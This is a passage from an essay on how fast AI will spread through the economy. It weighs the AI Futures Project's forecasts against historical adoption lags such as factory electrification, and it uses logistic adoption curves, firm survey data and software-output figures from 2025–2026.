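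The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, replied that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. It also expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and eventually to become so capable that today's judgements of what they can't do no longer matter. Such systems could do much of the work of adoption themselves. People had to redesign mills around electric motors, but an AI system could study how a company works, rewrite its software and train its staff. It could also take over whole jobs, leaving fewer staff to train.

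This is a serious objection, because part of the delay in every case above came from people who had to work out how to use the new thing. In the 1890s manufacturers saw electricity as a way to bring power to the mill and took years to think of using it to rearrange the machines. A good adviser could have told them at once, but could not have made the old mill wear out sooner or built the power stations that made electricity cheap. AI should therefore be able to speed up its own adoption most in offices, where the old equipment is largely software and costs little to replace. A new firm with hardly any employees might not need to persuade existing firms to change. It could take their customers, much as newcomers with electric mills could undersell the owners of old ones. It would still need licences and someone who could be held legally liable when things went wrong.

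How fast physical work changes depends largely on how quickly robots can learn, which is still unsettled. Self-driving cars took well over a decade of testing to carry paying passengers in a few cities. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in hours, and sees this as a sign of how little practice a better learner would need. In the discussion under its essay, a reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted this explanation. To turn a motorcycle right, the rider has to push the handlebars briefly to the left, and most pupils do this without being told or noticing. The reader suspected that they draw on evolved abilities that a machine would lack. The answer was that people may instead be reusing what they have learned from other tasks, and that a robot that had already learned to walk might have the same advantage.

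*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) was finished before either essay appeared, but its explanation of such quarrels fits this one quite well. It sorts people into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Some members of each camp are certain, and others speak only of what is likely. Fisher and Severini conclude that the camps disagree less about the machines than about how technology has developed in the past and whether it will go on developing in the same way. They picture the future as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. Growth explodes if innovations multiply faster, stagnates if bottlenecks do, and stays steady if the two keep pace. Which of these futures people expect depends partly on the stretch of history they look at. Those who start with the forty-five years of the electric motor expect decades, while those who start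 with the shrinking lags of the last two centuries expect the next lag to be short.

Fisher and Severini give an example of each habit going wrong. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and wrote in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who prefers curves that level off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent. It is now around 92 per cent in the United States.

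They go too far, however, in saying that the answers to such questions can't be scientifically proved. Events proved both Adams and Modis wrong. Nobody can prove today how AI will have changed the economy by 2050, but the views of Narayanan and Kapoor and of the AI Futures Project lead to different expectations for the next few years, and statisticians are already collecting some of the relevant figures.

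### AI use in late 2026

People have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Figures like this are the best evidence for the AI Futures Project's claim about speed, but the reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles also questioned whether ChatGPT is a new technology or a very successful product. The distinction matters because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people in months if they already have phones and internet connections, which took decades to spread.

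Firms have been slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, by their answers to the same Census Bureau question. It is tempting to extend this with the S-shaped curve that researchers have used since the 1950s to describe the spread of new technology:

share of users = *M* / (1 + *e*⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇᵗ⁾)

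*M* is the ceiling, *t* is time, *b* sets the speed and *a* is the date at which the curve reaches half its height. If every firm will eventually use AI, *M* is 100 per cent, and the curve through the two readings reaches half of all firms after another three and a half years and 65 per cent after five. If *M* is 50 per cent, the share after five years is 45 per cent, and if *M* is 30 per cent, it is 30 per cent. All three curves fit both readings exactly. Modis was wrong about the internet because he misjudged *M*, which is hard to estimate from early figures.

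The share of firms using AI also doesn't show how much they use it. A firm counts as an adopter whether one person drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole business has been rebuilt around AI. By the same measure, the mill at Taftville would have counted as electrified in 1895. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about individuals. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, but it helped with only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

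There is less evidence of rebuilding. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 per cent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit was 37 per cent, no higher than the year before. On David's account, we would expect this pattern early on, when firms are paying for the new system and have not yet rearranged the work. Profits would look the same, however, if AI were never going to raise them much, or if competition passed the savings on to customers, so this figure doesn't show which side is right.

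Software should show the effects of AI before other industries do, since programmers were early users and don't need to rebuild factories to use it. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. The number of software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Before a program is released, somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it together with everything else, and people will download it only if they want it.
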